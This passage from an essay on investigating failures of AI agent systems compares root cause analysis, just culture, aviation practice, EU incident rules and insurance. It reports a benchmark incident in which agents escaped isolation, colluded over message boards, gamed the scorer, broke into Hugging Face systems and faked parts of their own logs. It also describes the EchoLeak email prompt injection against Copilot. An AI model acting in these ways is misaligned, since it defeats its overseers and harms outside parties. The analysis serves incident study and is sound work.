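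Investigators can meet this objection by finding the factors first and ranking the remedies afterwards. Peerally and colleagues suggest analysing many incidents together to see which hazards do the most harm, and they think a hierarchy of controls is worth evaluating. In the refund case, a payment cap and an automatic check against the order would rank above a reminder to the reviewer, because they don't depend on anyone's attention. The objection does hold for reports that only list factors. Investigators who look for one decisive error avoid the problem only by choosing what to fix before anyone has compared the remedies.

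Systemic findings are also hard to refute. An investigator can find heavy workloads and patchy communication in most hospitals on most days, including days when nothing goes wrong. A finding that workload contributed to a loss is of little use unless a test could show it to be false. The refund company could add some false overpayments to the reviewer's queue and see whether the reviewer caught more of them at 100 approvals a day than at 300. If not, the workload finding would be wrong, or at least much weaker.

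The NHS approach does little to encourage such tests. One of the eight questions in the tool that Challinor and colleagues used gives credit for avoiding counterfactual reasoning, and PSIRF excludes any attempt to determine whether an incident was preventable. These rules are presumably meant to prevent the "should have" statements that Dekker dislikes, which hospitals have good reason to avoid. But calling something a contributing factor already makes a counterfactual claim, and every recommendation predicts that a change will help. Those claims are harder to check when investigators leave them unstated.

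Another objection is cost, which also applies to root cause analysis. American Nurse estimates that a root cause analysis takes 20 to 90 person-hours. At $50 an hour, that is $1,000 to $4,500, which could exceed the $3,780 that the refund company lost. Investigations can also be hard on the people running them. Liepelt and Kirchhoff interviewed nine managers at a Norwegian hospital that was investigating the death of a baby during labour. The managers struggled with unclear roles and with the emotional strain of supporting grieving staff while dealing with the bereaved family.

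NHS England and the London Protocol both respond by recommending fewer investigations. At Challinor's trust, the number of comprehensive investigations fell from 28 in one year to seven in another. This saves effort only if the trust picks the right seven. PSIRF is supposed to direct attention to the incidents a trust can learn most from instead of those with the worst outcomes, yet all seven involved a death. National rules on investigating deaths may explain some of that, but the trust could easily have learned more from a less serious incident with an unfamiliar cause.

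Finally, an investigator can always go one level higher. A manager set the reviewer's workload to fit a budget, and the budget came from a board worried about competitors that pay refunds faster. An analyst using CAST also has to choose where to stop when drawing the system's boundary. Peerally and colleagues saw the opposite fault in hospitals, where investigators stopped at causes that their own organisation could handle.

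A sensible rule is for investigators to continue until they reach someone who can make a useful change, and to refer anything that person can't change to a body that can. Peerally and colleagues give the example of a product that needs redesigning, which might become obvious only when someone compares incidents from many hospitals. Two investigators might still apply the rule differently.

### Fewer accidents afterwards?

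No published study appears to show that choosing a multi-cause method over root cause analysis led to fewer later accidents. The ten Veterans Affairs studies compared hospitals before and after particular changes, all of which came from root cause analyses. Challinor and colleagues did not measure later harm, and they say there is little robust evidence that systems-based investigations even produce better safety solutions.

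England's move to PSIRF could eventually provide some evidence. Researchers led from the universities of Leeds and Nottingham began a national evaluation in May 2022. Nottingham University Business School's *The Response Study* describes the evaluation as covering both how hospitals implement PSIRF and what effect it has.

Measuring that effect will be difficult. PSIRF abolished the "Serious Incident" category, so a fall in recorded serious incidents would not be evidence of better care. Reports could also rise while care improves, if staff feel safer reporting mistakes. Researchers would do better to count events that are hard to overlook or reclassify, such as wrong lenses and surgical objects left inside patients, and to compare the 17 organisations that tested PSIRF early with others that adopted it later. Such events are rare at any one hospital, so a modest benefit might take years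 to detect.

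## Using automated attribution inside an investigation

A company can use an attribution tool as part of a wider investigation. The tool can search a long trace quickly and, if it can rerun the system, test whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. Investigators can then use its findings as evidence while they work out why one bad step was enough to cause harm, which usually means consulting records and people outside the trace. This works only if they can get that other evidence and know how far to trust the tool.

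### The information each kind of cause requires

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors stay the same from run to run. They include the training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, or harness, around the model. One example is the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI said the problem may have come from combining changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

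Contextual factors depend on the particular use. The task may be vague, a tool may be broken or more powerful than the job needs, or information may be missing, outdated or malicious.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Ezell and colleagues use these words to label visible behaviour and don't claim that an agent has a human-like mind. This partly answers the objection that Lasser-Chere and her co-authors raised. Ezell and colleagues place cognitive errors closest to the incident and treat them as results of the other two kinds of factor.

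Investigators need different records for different kinds of cause. They can look for cognitive errors in the activity log, which contains the agent's reasoning, responses and actions. The log also shows some system and contextual factors, but investigators need change logs to find out whether a recent update caused the problem, and records of each tool's version, permissions and state. An attribution tool that reads only the activity log therefore has most of the information needed to describe the agent's error, but much less of the information needed to explain it.

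EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an email containing hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two errors would probably need different fixes.

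They recommend that an incident report give the exact version of the system, the tools it used and a redacted log. They also recommend that developers keep the complete logs for investigators, and keep them longer for agents that handle money. Default retention periods can be short. Anthropic's was 30 days when they wrote, so a company that discovered a wrong refund in a quarterly audit might find that the log had already been deleted.

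The framework covers most of the refund case. The $5,000 limit is outdated information, the missing cap is excessive access to a tool, and the checking agent's narrow instruction is an underspecified system prompt. The reviewer's 300 approvals a day don't clearly fit any of its categories. They would fit in HFACS, one of the models for the framework, but the framework's three categories mostly concern the agent and its immediate surroundings. Ezell and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, and an investigator would have to add the managers, as CAST does.

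### From input to governance response

Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where staff review cases of harm to learn from them without blaming anyone. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar reviews for clinical AI. Reviewers would trace the risk from the patient's details and the AI's input, through the AI's output and how the screen presented it, to how the clinician interpreted it, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. They would also ask how anyone noticed the problem and how the hospital responded. This method, called "tool-in-loop attribution", is meant to avoid putting all the blame on either the AI or the clinician.

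Reviewers then classify the case by trigger, mechanism, clinical pathway and corrective action. In one example, a new patient's records listed 10 mg of methotrexate, a drug for her arthritis, but not how often she took it. Her pill bottle was labeled for daily use, and the AI recommended a daily refill, which could have killed her because the safe schedule is weekly. The trigger was the incomplete record and the mislabeled bottle, and the mechanism was the model's reliance on the wrong label. The clinical pathway was a dangerous recommendation. The corrective actions included an automatic check of the drug's dosing frequency and a pharmacist's review of risky refills.

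Mui and colleagues also have a sensible rule for missing evidence. If nobody kept the logs, reviewers still classify the case as well as they can and record the missing logs as a weakness that the hospital may need to fix. AI tools may help annotate cases and find patterns, but people make the final classification. Every review must make someone responsible for the corrective action and set a deadline.

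The evidence for the method is limited. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications in five cases, but both appear from their initials to be authors of the paper. The cases were short scenarios put to language models, so no clinician acted on the output. In all five, the mechanism was the model's failure to take something into account, so the method was not tested on later parts of the path, such as a confusing screen or a hurried doctor. The corrective actions are more promising. Each set starts with a check or a required calculation, whereas hospital investigations often recommend more training.

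### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in an isolated environment, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

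The question "which agent, at which step?" is hard even to pose for an event like this. The usual definition of a decisive error assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time, but here tens of thousands ran in parallel, each with its own transcript. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the researchers had to estimate the order of events. Any claim about the earliest error would depend on that estimate.

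There are several candidates. An agent named PHASEONE10841 started the main message board on 8 July, but other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, which PHASEONE10841 had not found. If agents arrived at the same idea independently, stopping one of them would probably have changed little. OpenAI had also unintentionally run something close to a but-for test. On 6 July it replaced the service agents had been using to communicate, which erased their earlier messages. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents were exchanging messages again.

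A second agent coordinated much of the effort to cheat on the benchmark, but it was not one of the main organisers of the attack. Nine of 30 sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. A third agent, 38148c, found the first way into Hugging Face's systems. That discovery is probably the best candidate for a decisive step, since without it the break-in might have come later or not at all. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily test this, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that the company has since locked away.

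Knowing which agent did what first still helps engineers close the route it used and helps investigators choose which transcripts to read. But counts across many agents were more useful for explaining why the incident happened. In its technical report, OpenAI found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as any other, which an investigator could not have learned from any single transcript.

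### Conditions that the reports name

| Condition | Kind | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Training had rewarded some agents for probing beyond the limits of their tasks | Design | OpenAI |
| Agents shared a software service that did not keep their activity separate | Design | METR |
| Some tasks were impossible to solve as intended | Evaluation | OpenAI, METR |
| The tests ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products | Evaluation | OpenAI, METR |
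| Tens of thousands of agents ran at once, some of them for days | Evaluation | METR |
| Agents expected a check on their methods that did not exist | Evaluation | METR |
| On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to agents using a message board, and advised that the test need not stop | Organisation | OpenAI |
| Leaders were not aware of the board's significance when tests resumed on 7 July | Organisation | OpenAI |
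| Monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on coding work, not on research tests | Organisation | OpenAI |

The agents' transcripts contain evidence of some of these conditions, such as the impossible tasks, but not of the alert on 27 June or the decision to resume. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the training is a system factor, the impossible tasks are contextual, and an agent's decision to join the attack is a cognitive error. The last three rows again have no clear category. An analyst using CAST would concentrate on them, because staff at one level knew about the board and leaders at another did not realise its importance. OpenAI now plans to define when staff must escalate such behaviour and who can halt a test.

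OpenAI also tested one of the conditions. It built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, then ran the model with the instructions and supporting software from its products. Adding these could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. This applies the but-for test to a condition surrounding the agents instead of to one agent's action, which attribution tools rarely do. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary. It had deliberately left some safeguards out of the original tests to measure what the models could do.

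### How the reports frame the cause

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents. This explanation includes several causes, but all of them concern the models and the test. OpenAI discusses the missed signals elsewhere in the report and says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The caution about hindsight is fair, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and staff did investigate it. The word "rare" is also questionable, because OpenAI says agents had been leaving notes for one another since May.

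Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered the same report and put the organisational failures first. Its readers could attribute the breach to different causes than people who read OpenAI's section on alignment in that report.

METR and Redwood worked under terms that excluded the training behind the behaviour, the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's own response. OpenAI did ask them to examine whether the benchmark had contributed. They concluded that it had, and the 93% figure supports that conclusion. But Lundberg's principle applies to terms of reference as well as to manuals, so the researchers' silence about management is not a finding that management did well.

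The accounts also differ about what the agents wanted. In July, Fortune (2026) described them as looking for the benchmark's answers, and OpenAI's report also says they wanted solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and within hours they had found a way to produce answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. Their written reasoning shows that they also expected a check on how they had obtained those answers. The difference affects the remedy, because better protection for answer keys would help against agents looking for solutions but do less against agents trying to fool a scorer.

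METR has separately called for independent investigations into the "root cause" of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. They would trace the cause further back than the agents' actions but, as Rasmussen's stop-rule predicts, would stop at training, where AI researchers know how to look.

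### AI agents as investigators

The METR and Redwood researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reviewing, and one summary did not make clear that the behaviour it described was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The researchers found no case of the model lying to them but could not rule out that it had.

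In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. The fakes the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot, but more careful ones would have been harder to detect. To check for missing records, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

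An attribution tool would face the same difficulties, and its users need the same kind of information about its mistakes and the gaps in its evidence.

### What a usable output contains

The best tools choose the same step as experts in fewer than half of the Who&When failures. An investigator who receives only "intake agent, step 2" cannot tell whether this is one of the good answers. A more useful output would contain:

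- A ranked set of candidates, with ties shown as ties.
- The test that each candidate passed, including what the tool changed, how it treated the later steps, how many replays it ran, and what happened without the change. If a candidate rests only on a model's opinion, the output should label it as an opinion.
- The possible answer "no decisive step", kept separate from "could not tell".
- The conditions outside the trace that nobody has examined yet.
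- The tool's measured error rate on similar failures, with the number of cases behind it.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, recommend a similar approach to testing agents that act on people's behalf. They propose separate judgements on matters such as outcome and authority instead of one score, and an unknown result on a required check never counts as a pass. They also want the record to keep contradictory observations instead of replacing them with an agent's narrative. The proposal has no empirical support yet, but the rule about unknown results is easy to adopt.

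The list of unexamined conditions is the hardest part to produce, because software cannot list a condition that nobody has described to it. A tool can record which files, instructions and settings it had access to. The company could supply the rest as a standard checklist that covers staffing, who can stop the system, and the records that Ezell and colleagues recommend.

### The output for the refund

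Suppose a tool replays the refund in a copy of the system that cannot move real money. It corrects one step at a time and reruns the later steps. All the results here are invented.

| Rank | Candidate | Change tested | Replays without an overpayment | Did the action conflict with the agent's instructions or input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake agent, step 2 | Wrote $420 | 20 of 20 | Yes, the customer asked for $420 |
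| 2= | Policy agent, step 3 | Quoted $500 | 19 of 20 | No |
| 2= | Checking agent, step 4 | Rejected the request | 20 of 20 | No |
| 2= | Payment agent, step 5 | Held the payment | 20 of 20 | No |
| – | Comparison | Kept the $4,200 and reran steps 3 to 5 unchanged | 0 of 20 | – |

The rest of the output would read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decisive step | Intake agent, step 2, if "decisive" means the earliest mistake whose correction prevents the loss |
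| Repeatability | In 200 new attempts at step 2, the intake agent wrote the wrong amount once |
| Not examined | Who maintains the policy file; why the credentials have no cap; the reviewer's screen and workload; why the checking agent's instructions leave out the order; earlier overpayments |
| Gaps in the record | The reviewer's actions |
| Error rate | In 40 past refund failures, the first-ranked step matched the investigators' choice 24 times (60%). The tool also reported a mistake in 6 of 40 refunds that had gone correctly |

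All four corrections worked almost every time, so the replays alone would not have put the intake agent first. It ranks first because its action contradicted the customer's message, which an investigator can check by reading two lines of the trace. The policy agent's one unsuccessful replay is too little evidence to rank it differently from the other two.

A better prompt for the intake agent is probably not the best repair, since the repeatability figure shows that the agent usually copied the amount correctly. But if it made the same error once in every 200 requests, it would still get one or two amounts wrong each day when handling 300 requests. This strengthens the case for checking each payment against the order.

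With only 40 cases, a measured error rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 45% to 74%. The company needs to test the tool on its own refunds, because accuracy on web-browsing tasks may not carry over to payments.

The investigator then has to check the unexamined conditions on the list by opening the policy file, looking up the credentials and talking to the reviewer. If a cap turns out to have been feasible, an engineer can add one to the copy of the system and replay the run with the $4,200 left in place.

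In the duplicate refund, every agent followed its instructions, so the same tool should return "no decisive step". If the log did not include those instructions, the tool should return "could not tell".

Replaying every failed run this thoroughly would be expensive. A developer sorting through hundreds of failures on test tasks can manage with a ranked list and an error rate. The full output makes more sense for failures that have cost someone money or caused other harm, and for minor ones that keep recurring.

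## What attribution can and cannot settle about accountability

The invented output for the refund is good evidence that the intake agent made the earliest mistake and that correcting it would have saved the money. The company's directors would still want to know who has to explain the loss, who deserves criticism and who should pay. Further replays would not settle these questions, because the answers depend mostly on rules, job descriptions and contracts that existed before the run began.

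### Causing, being at fault, answering and paying

A clerk who copies a wrong limit from the official file helps to cause a loss but is not at fault. An engineer who breaks a safety rule is at fault even if the system never goes wrong and no loss follows. A manager who did not contribute to a failure may still have to answer for it, which means explaining it and seeing that the company repairs the damage. Liability is a legal duty to pay or put something right, and the law sometimes places it on people who did nothing wrong.

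Three additions to the refund story separate these ideas. A written company rule requires a cap on any credentials that can move money, and an engineer ignored it to save time. The head of refunds is responsible for the whole process but started the job only a week before the loss. The customer, who asked for $420, still has the extra $3,780.

| Question | Answer for the refund | Where to find the evidence |
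|---|---|---|
| What caused the loss? | The intake agent's slip and the four other conditions | The trace, replays and configuration records |
| Who was at fault? | The engineer who ignored the rule | The rule, and what the engineer knew about it |
| Who must answer for it? | The head of refunds | Job descriptions and delegations of authority |
| Who is liable? | Probably the customer, for the $3,780 | The law on mistaken payments |

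The last row follows a rule in most legal systems that a person who receives money by mistake must return it, though there are exceptions, such as for people who have spent it in good faith.

The head of refunds does not appear in the trace, but she is still accountable because her job gives her both a duty to run refunds safely and the authority to change the agents' instructions, hire reviewers or insist on a cap. If she had the duty without the authority, she would be a moral crumple zone. A sensible board would not blame her for what she inherited, but would expect her to explain it and say what she will change.

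The trace can still affect the other answers. It might show that the reviewer never opened the payment, which would be relevant to fault. Someone who sues for negligence normally also has to show that the breach of duty caused the loss. If a replay showed the payment agent getting around a $500 cap by sending nine smaller payments, the engineer would still have broken the rule, but the breach would not have caused the loss.

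The intake agent belongs only in the first row. Lasser-Chere and colleagues point out that progressive discipline and accountability chains assume a subject who persists over time and is responsible for choices. A written warning would not make the agent more careful. Like a pump's record, its record of past errors is still useful evidence of how reliable it will be under similar conditions.

### Who authorised the agent

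Reid and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attribution. Causal attribution identifies the agent that caused an outcome, while principal attribution identifies the person or organisation that authorised the agent's action. Almost all the tools and benchmarks described so far attempt only causal attribution.

Principal attribution can fail even when investigators know exactly which agent acted. Reid and colleagues give three reasons: several people or systems may share one service account, an agent may serve many users without recording whose task it is doing, or the company's identity system may not link agents to accountable people. If the payment agent used the same account as payroll, the bank's records would show only that "finance" had sent $4,200.

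The remedies are to give each agent its own lasting identity, its own permissions and a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. Reid and colleagues say the technology for this already exists in mature standards. An auditor would then know whom to ask about the credentials, but these measures would not help explain why the intake agent wrote $4,200.

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't settle what that person authorised. In one invented example, a buyer allows a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises that the figure should have been $10,000, and corrects it while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer had originally authorised that amount, and the seller had no reason to doubt it. Since two companies are involved, the buyer would have to use the marketplace's dispute process. A better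 trace would confirm the order of events, which nobody disputes, but it wouldn't settle who bears the cost.

Reid and colleagues also recommend making system owners, approvers and the people in charge of particular controls accountable before anything goes wrong. This would work even when a failure has many contributing causes. In the duplicate refund, for example, the owner of the refund process would still have to explain why nobody checked for earlier payments.

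A company could name an owner who has no real power. Reid and colleagues partly guard against this by advising that human reviewers need authority to stop or roll back an agent's actions, and that companies should set a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds that limit, the company must slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers. A company with such a limit could not easily blame a reviewer who had 300 approvals a day. But Reid and colleagues do not test whether companies that follow this advice assign responsibility more fairly.

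### Just culture and its limits

Hospitals and airlines have argued for decades about how to treat people involved in a failure. In *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, Paradiso (2022) writes that definitions of just culture vary, but the most common one holds organisations accountable for the systems they design and employees accountable for the choices they make within them. Under that definition, the refund company is accountable for the reviewer's workload, and the engineer is accountable for ignoring the rule about caps.

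In *Just Culture*, Dekker asks who was hurt, what they need, and whose obligation it is to meet that need, instead of which rule someone broke and what the penalty should be. The refund company lost money, but the reviewer may also have suffered if colleagues believe the reviewer let the payment through. The reviewer may need a manager to say openly that 90 seconds was too little time. The manager has an obligation to repair that harm whether or not anyone was at fault, and an attribution tool would not identify this obligation.

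The case of RaDonda Vaught, an American nurse, shows why people in healthcare care about this. In December 2017 she gave a patient, Charlene Murphey, the wrong drug, and Murphey died. Vaught reported the mistake herself. According to Paradiso, a federal report found many deficiencies in the hospital's systems, and the hospital had neglected to report the death. Vaught lost her job and her nursing licence, and a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. The court sentenced her to three years' probation.

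Paradiso believes that prosecutions like this discourage people from reporting mistakes. Fear was already common before the trial. In a 2021 survey of 191,977 staff at 320 hospitals, more than 45% thought their mistakes counted against them, and more than 59% worried that mistakes stayed in their personnel files. The survey measured fear, not how often hospitals punished anyone, and it cannot show that fear reduced reporting.

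The physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009) that hospitals had taken "no blame" too far. They accepted that most errors are honest slips in badly designed systems, but noted that some clinicians repeatedly ignored proven, easy precautions such as cleaning their hands between patients. Wachter and Pronovost proposed penalties for this, such as a week's suspension from treating patients, once a hospital had made the precaution practical, explained it and checked compliance fairly.

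Their conditions produce sensible results in the refund case. The rule about caps was clear and easy to follow, so it would be fair to penalize an engineer who kept ignoring it. The reviewer could not check 300 payments properly, so a penalty would be unfair even if a company rule required a careful check of each one.

Dekker would ask who decides which side of the line an action falls on. If the head of refunds decides, she has a reason to see a violation by the engineer where an outsider might see a deadline that she or her predecessor had set. Paradiso goes further than this question requires. She wants criminal investigations only where a nurse intended harm, and unconditional support for people who make honest errors or risky decisions that the system forced on them. Prosecutors argued that Vaught had overridden the medicine cabinet's controls and missed several warnings. A person can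 think her conviction did more harm than good and still want someone other than the hospital to examine that kind of conduct.

### The problem of many hands

Safety scientists who replace one culprit with a dozen contributing factors face an objection from political theory. Dennis Thompson named it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in small ways, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible for the result, because each can truthfully say that the others contributed too.

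Everyone in the refund company example could use this excuse. The engineer can say that the checking agent should have caught the error, and whoever wrote that agent's instructions can say that the cap should have caught it. Each person could even cite the equal shares of $756 that a Shapley calculation assigns to the five conditions and claim to be only one-fifth responsible.

Thompson argued that officials remain personally responsible for their own contributions, and he rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same anyway. On this view, shares of responsibility do not have to add up to 100%, so the out-of-date policy file does not make the engineer's failure to set a cap any less serious.

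Accountability is harder to assign when nobody was responsible for a condition that contributed to the failure. Nobody had the job of retiring old policy files, so nobody neglected it. The person to question is whoever assigns duties at the company, because that person could have assigned this necessary job. For each contributing factor, an investigator can ask who had the duty and, if nobody did, who could have created it. A list of factors then makes it easier to hold people to account, provided that investigators put names or job titles next to them.

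AI could make it harder to hold anyone responsible if people treat an agent as another party that shares the responsibility. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call a structure in which responsibility disappears an "ethics sink". They attribute these structures to decisions about how to design the technology and the institution, and deny that AI inevitably creates them. They also argue that institutions need people who respond to penalties, because that is how accountability changes behaviour.

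Schmitz and Bryson advise institutions to keep clear and just lines of human accountability, to make sure that people who work with AI can verify that it is functioning correctly, and to use AI only where it doesn't weaken the institution's ability to do its job. The refund company fails at verification because its reviewer has no time to do it. Schmitz and Bryson's argument is theoretical and concerns government departments, so it does not show how often ethics sinks arise. They do put the burden of explanation on whoever says that a system is too complicated for anyone to answer for it.

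### Strict liability

A legislature could make finding a culprit less important by imposing strict liability, under which a party must pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Suppose the refund company works for an online shop and the $3,780 left the shop's account. If companies that deploy AI agents were strictly liable, the shop would need to prove only that the company's system sent money it should not have. The shop would not have to show which agent erred or that anyone at the company was careless.

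This is attractive when the failure has several causes and the company holds all the logs. It also gives the company a reason to choose the safeguard that prevents the most losses for the least money, such as a payment cap, instead of the one that would look best in court.

Attribution would still matter after the company paid under strict liability. The company might try to recover the money from the model's vendor, and the two would then argue about whether the model or the missing cap was to blame. That dispute may be tolerable between large companies, since both can afford experts. Strict liability could be harsh on a small company that cannot inspect the model it uses. It would not help in the original refund case, in which the company lost its own money.

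Paying for harm is also different from explaining it. A strictly liable company could compensate the shop every month, treat the cost as a business expense and never explain why the overpayments continue. The people harmed may want that explanation as much as the money.

### How aviation divides the work

Annex 13 separates cause from fault and makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of a safety investigation. Courts and regulators can still pursue blame and liability, but in other proceedings. This is meant to encourage pilots, mechanics and managers to speak more freely to investigators, who are not collecting evidence against them.

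Countries apply the principle differently. In the United States, federal law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to determine the cause or probable cause of the accidents it investigates, but prohibits the use of any part of the Board's report in a civil suit for damages. Litigants can use the staff's factual reports, which describe the evidence without the Board's conclusions, so they have to argue cause with their own experts.

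The NTSB often names several conditions in one statement of probable cause and adds contributing factors, even though the term sounds like the single root cause that safety scientists reject. For the refund, such a statement might give the transfer of $4,200 without a check against the order as the probable cause, and the missing cap and the reviewer's workload as contributing factors.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau writes about contributing factors instead of a root cause. Roughly, a factor contributed if the accident would probably not have happened, or would probably have been less serious, without it. The bureau puts other factors that increased risk in a separate category. The reviewer's workload could belong in either category. If a reviewer with a lighter load of 100 approvals a day would still have missed the transfer 40% of the time, the lighter load would probably have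 prevented the loss, so the heavy one contributed. If the figure were 80%, the heavy load would only have increased the risk. Australian law keeps the bureau's final reports out of civil and criminal trials, although coroners may use them.

Because of the separation, families who sue an airline have to pay experts to repeat work that a public body has already done better. The separation also applies only in court, so newspapers can still report a probable cause as a verdict, which is IFALPA's complaint about the word "causes".

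For AI agents, the main obstacle is that the arrangement depends on an investigator independent of the operator. Amazon investigated the Kiro outage itself, and the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident did so under terms that excluded OpenAI's own response.

### What European rules ask for

The EU has written root cause analysis into its rules for the most capable AI models, though the wording differs between documents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a chapter of the EU's voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it promise to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, and where applicable to national authorities.

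Their reports must include the chain of events that led "directly or indirectly" to the incident and "a root cause analysis". Under the code, this analysis covers the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to generating them, including the inputs and any failures or circumventions of the company's safeguards. The analysis therefore covers multiple factors, despite the singular term "root cause". The code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum list, so a company can add other factors.

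The wording still focuses more on why the model produced an output than on why the output could do damage. In the refund case, it would clearly cover the $4,200 figure and the customer's message. The reviewer's workload did not help generate that figure, so a company could leave it out of the root cause analysis and mention it only in the chain of events, or not at all. In the Hugging Face incident, the wording would easily cover the impossible tasks but not the advice in June that the test need not stop.

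The timetable is sensible. A first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, but it need not include the root cause analysis. That is due in the final report, no later than 60 days after the company resolves the incident, and the company should send updates on what it knows every four weeks. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published a reporting template for these incidents on 4 November 2025 that follows the same list of information.

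The code also does what Reid and colleagues recommend and assigns responsibility in advance. Signatories must specify which levels of the organisation oversee serious risks, own those risks and respond to incidents. Under the standard arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run the business that creates it. The code lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, protection from retaliation for people who pass safety information to the authorities. This overlaps with just culture, but it protects the person who reports a problem more clearly than the person who made the mistake.

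Other AI systems come under Article 73 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some that affect people's health or rights. A refund system would probably not qualify. The European Commission's *Article 73* never uses the phrase "root cause". Providers must report a serious incident once they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Deadlines are shorter for deaths and the most disruptive incidents.

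Providers must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before they tell the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the "causes of the incident" (the wording is plural). A developer who rushed to rewrite the intake agent's prompt could destroy evidence. Replaying the run in a separate copy would leave the original intact.

The European Commission's draft form *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) asks for the provider's evaluation of "possible root causes /causative factors" in the final report. This wording is close to the compromise that aviation reached with "causes and/or contributing factors". The form ends with a statement that submitting it is not a conclusion that the AI system failed, or that it caused or contributed to the incident.

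That disclaimer is weaker than the American rule on NTSB reports. It limits what a provider admits by sending the form, but it doesn't restrict what anyone can do with the contents. The reports go to market surveillance authorities, which must take appropriate measures within seven days, and national authorities must inform the Commission immediately. Nothing in Article 73 keeps the reports out of damages suits. Other parts of the Act protect confidential business information, but that is a different safeguard.

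The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims of Article 73 as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. Aviation would assign the first two to different bodies. The code also combines them, because the AI Office both receives root cause analyses and enforces the law. A company's lawyers will therefore read the analysis before the regulator does, and they may prefer "the model produced an unexpected output" to "we ignored a warning in June".

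Experience with Article 73 of the EU AI Act will take time to accumulate. The Commission expected the article to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### What insurers propose to examine

Insurers have a financial interest in the cause of a loss, because it can determine whether they pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint whose contributors include people at insurance companies, proposes what investigators should examine after an incident involving an agent.

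Investigators would first reconstruct the run from its inputs, tool calls and decisions. They would then look beyond "the chatbot hallucinated" for root causes among the system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors that Ezell and colleagues distinguish. Their framework largely left out organisational decisions, which Trout and colleagues add. Investigators would therefore also ask whether the company used the system for something it was not designed to do, ignored warnings from testing, set its monitoring thresholds badly, or let staff come to rely too much on the agent. Trout and colleagues say this part matters as much as the technical analysis.

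In the refund case, these questions would lead investigators to the missing cap, the reviewer's workload and possibly the screen where the reviewer saw each payment. An insurer could also require a structured report before settling a large claim, as the blueprint recommends, which would give companies a stronger reason to investigate well than good intentions do.

Insurance contracts, however, can still require someone to choose a single cause. Trout and colleagues want insurers to be able to exclude losses that originate in the underlying language model, because so many companies use the same few models that one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. To apply the exclusion, a claims adjuster would have to decide whether a failure was more likely due to the model or to the software the company built around it. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the prompts on the model alone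 and checking the company's data and instructions.

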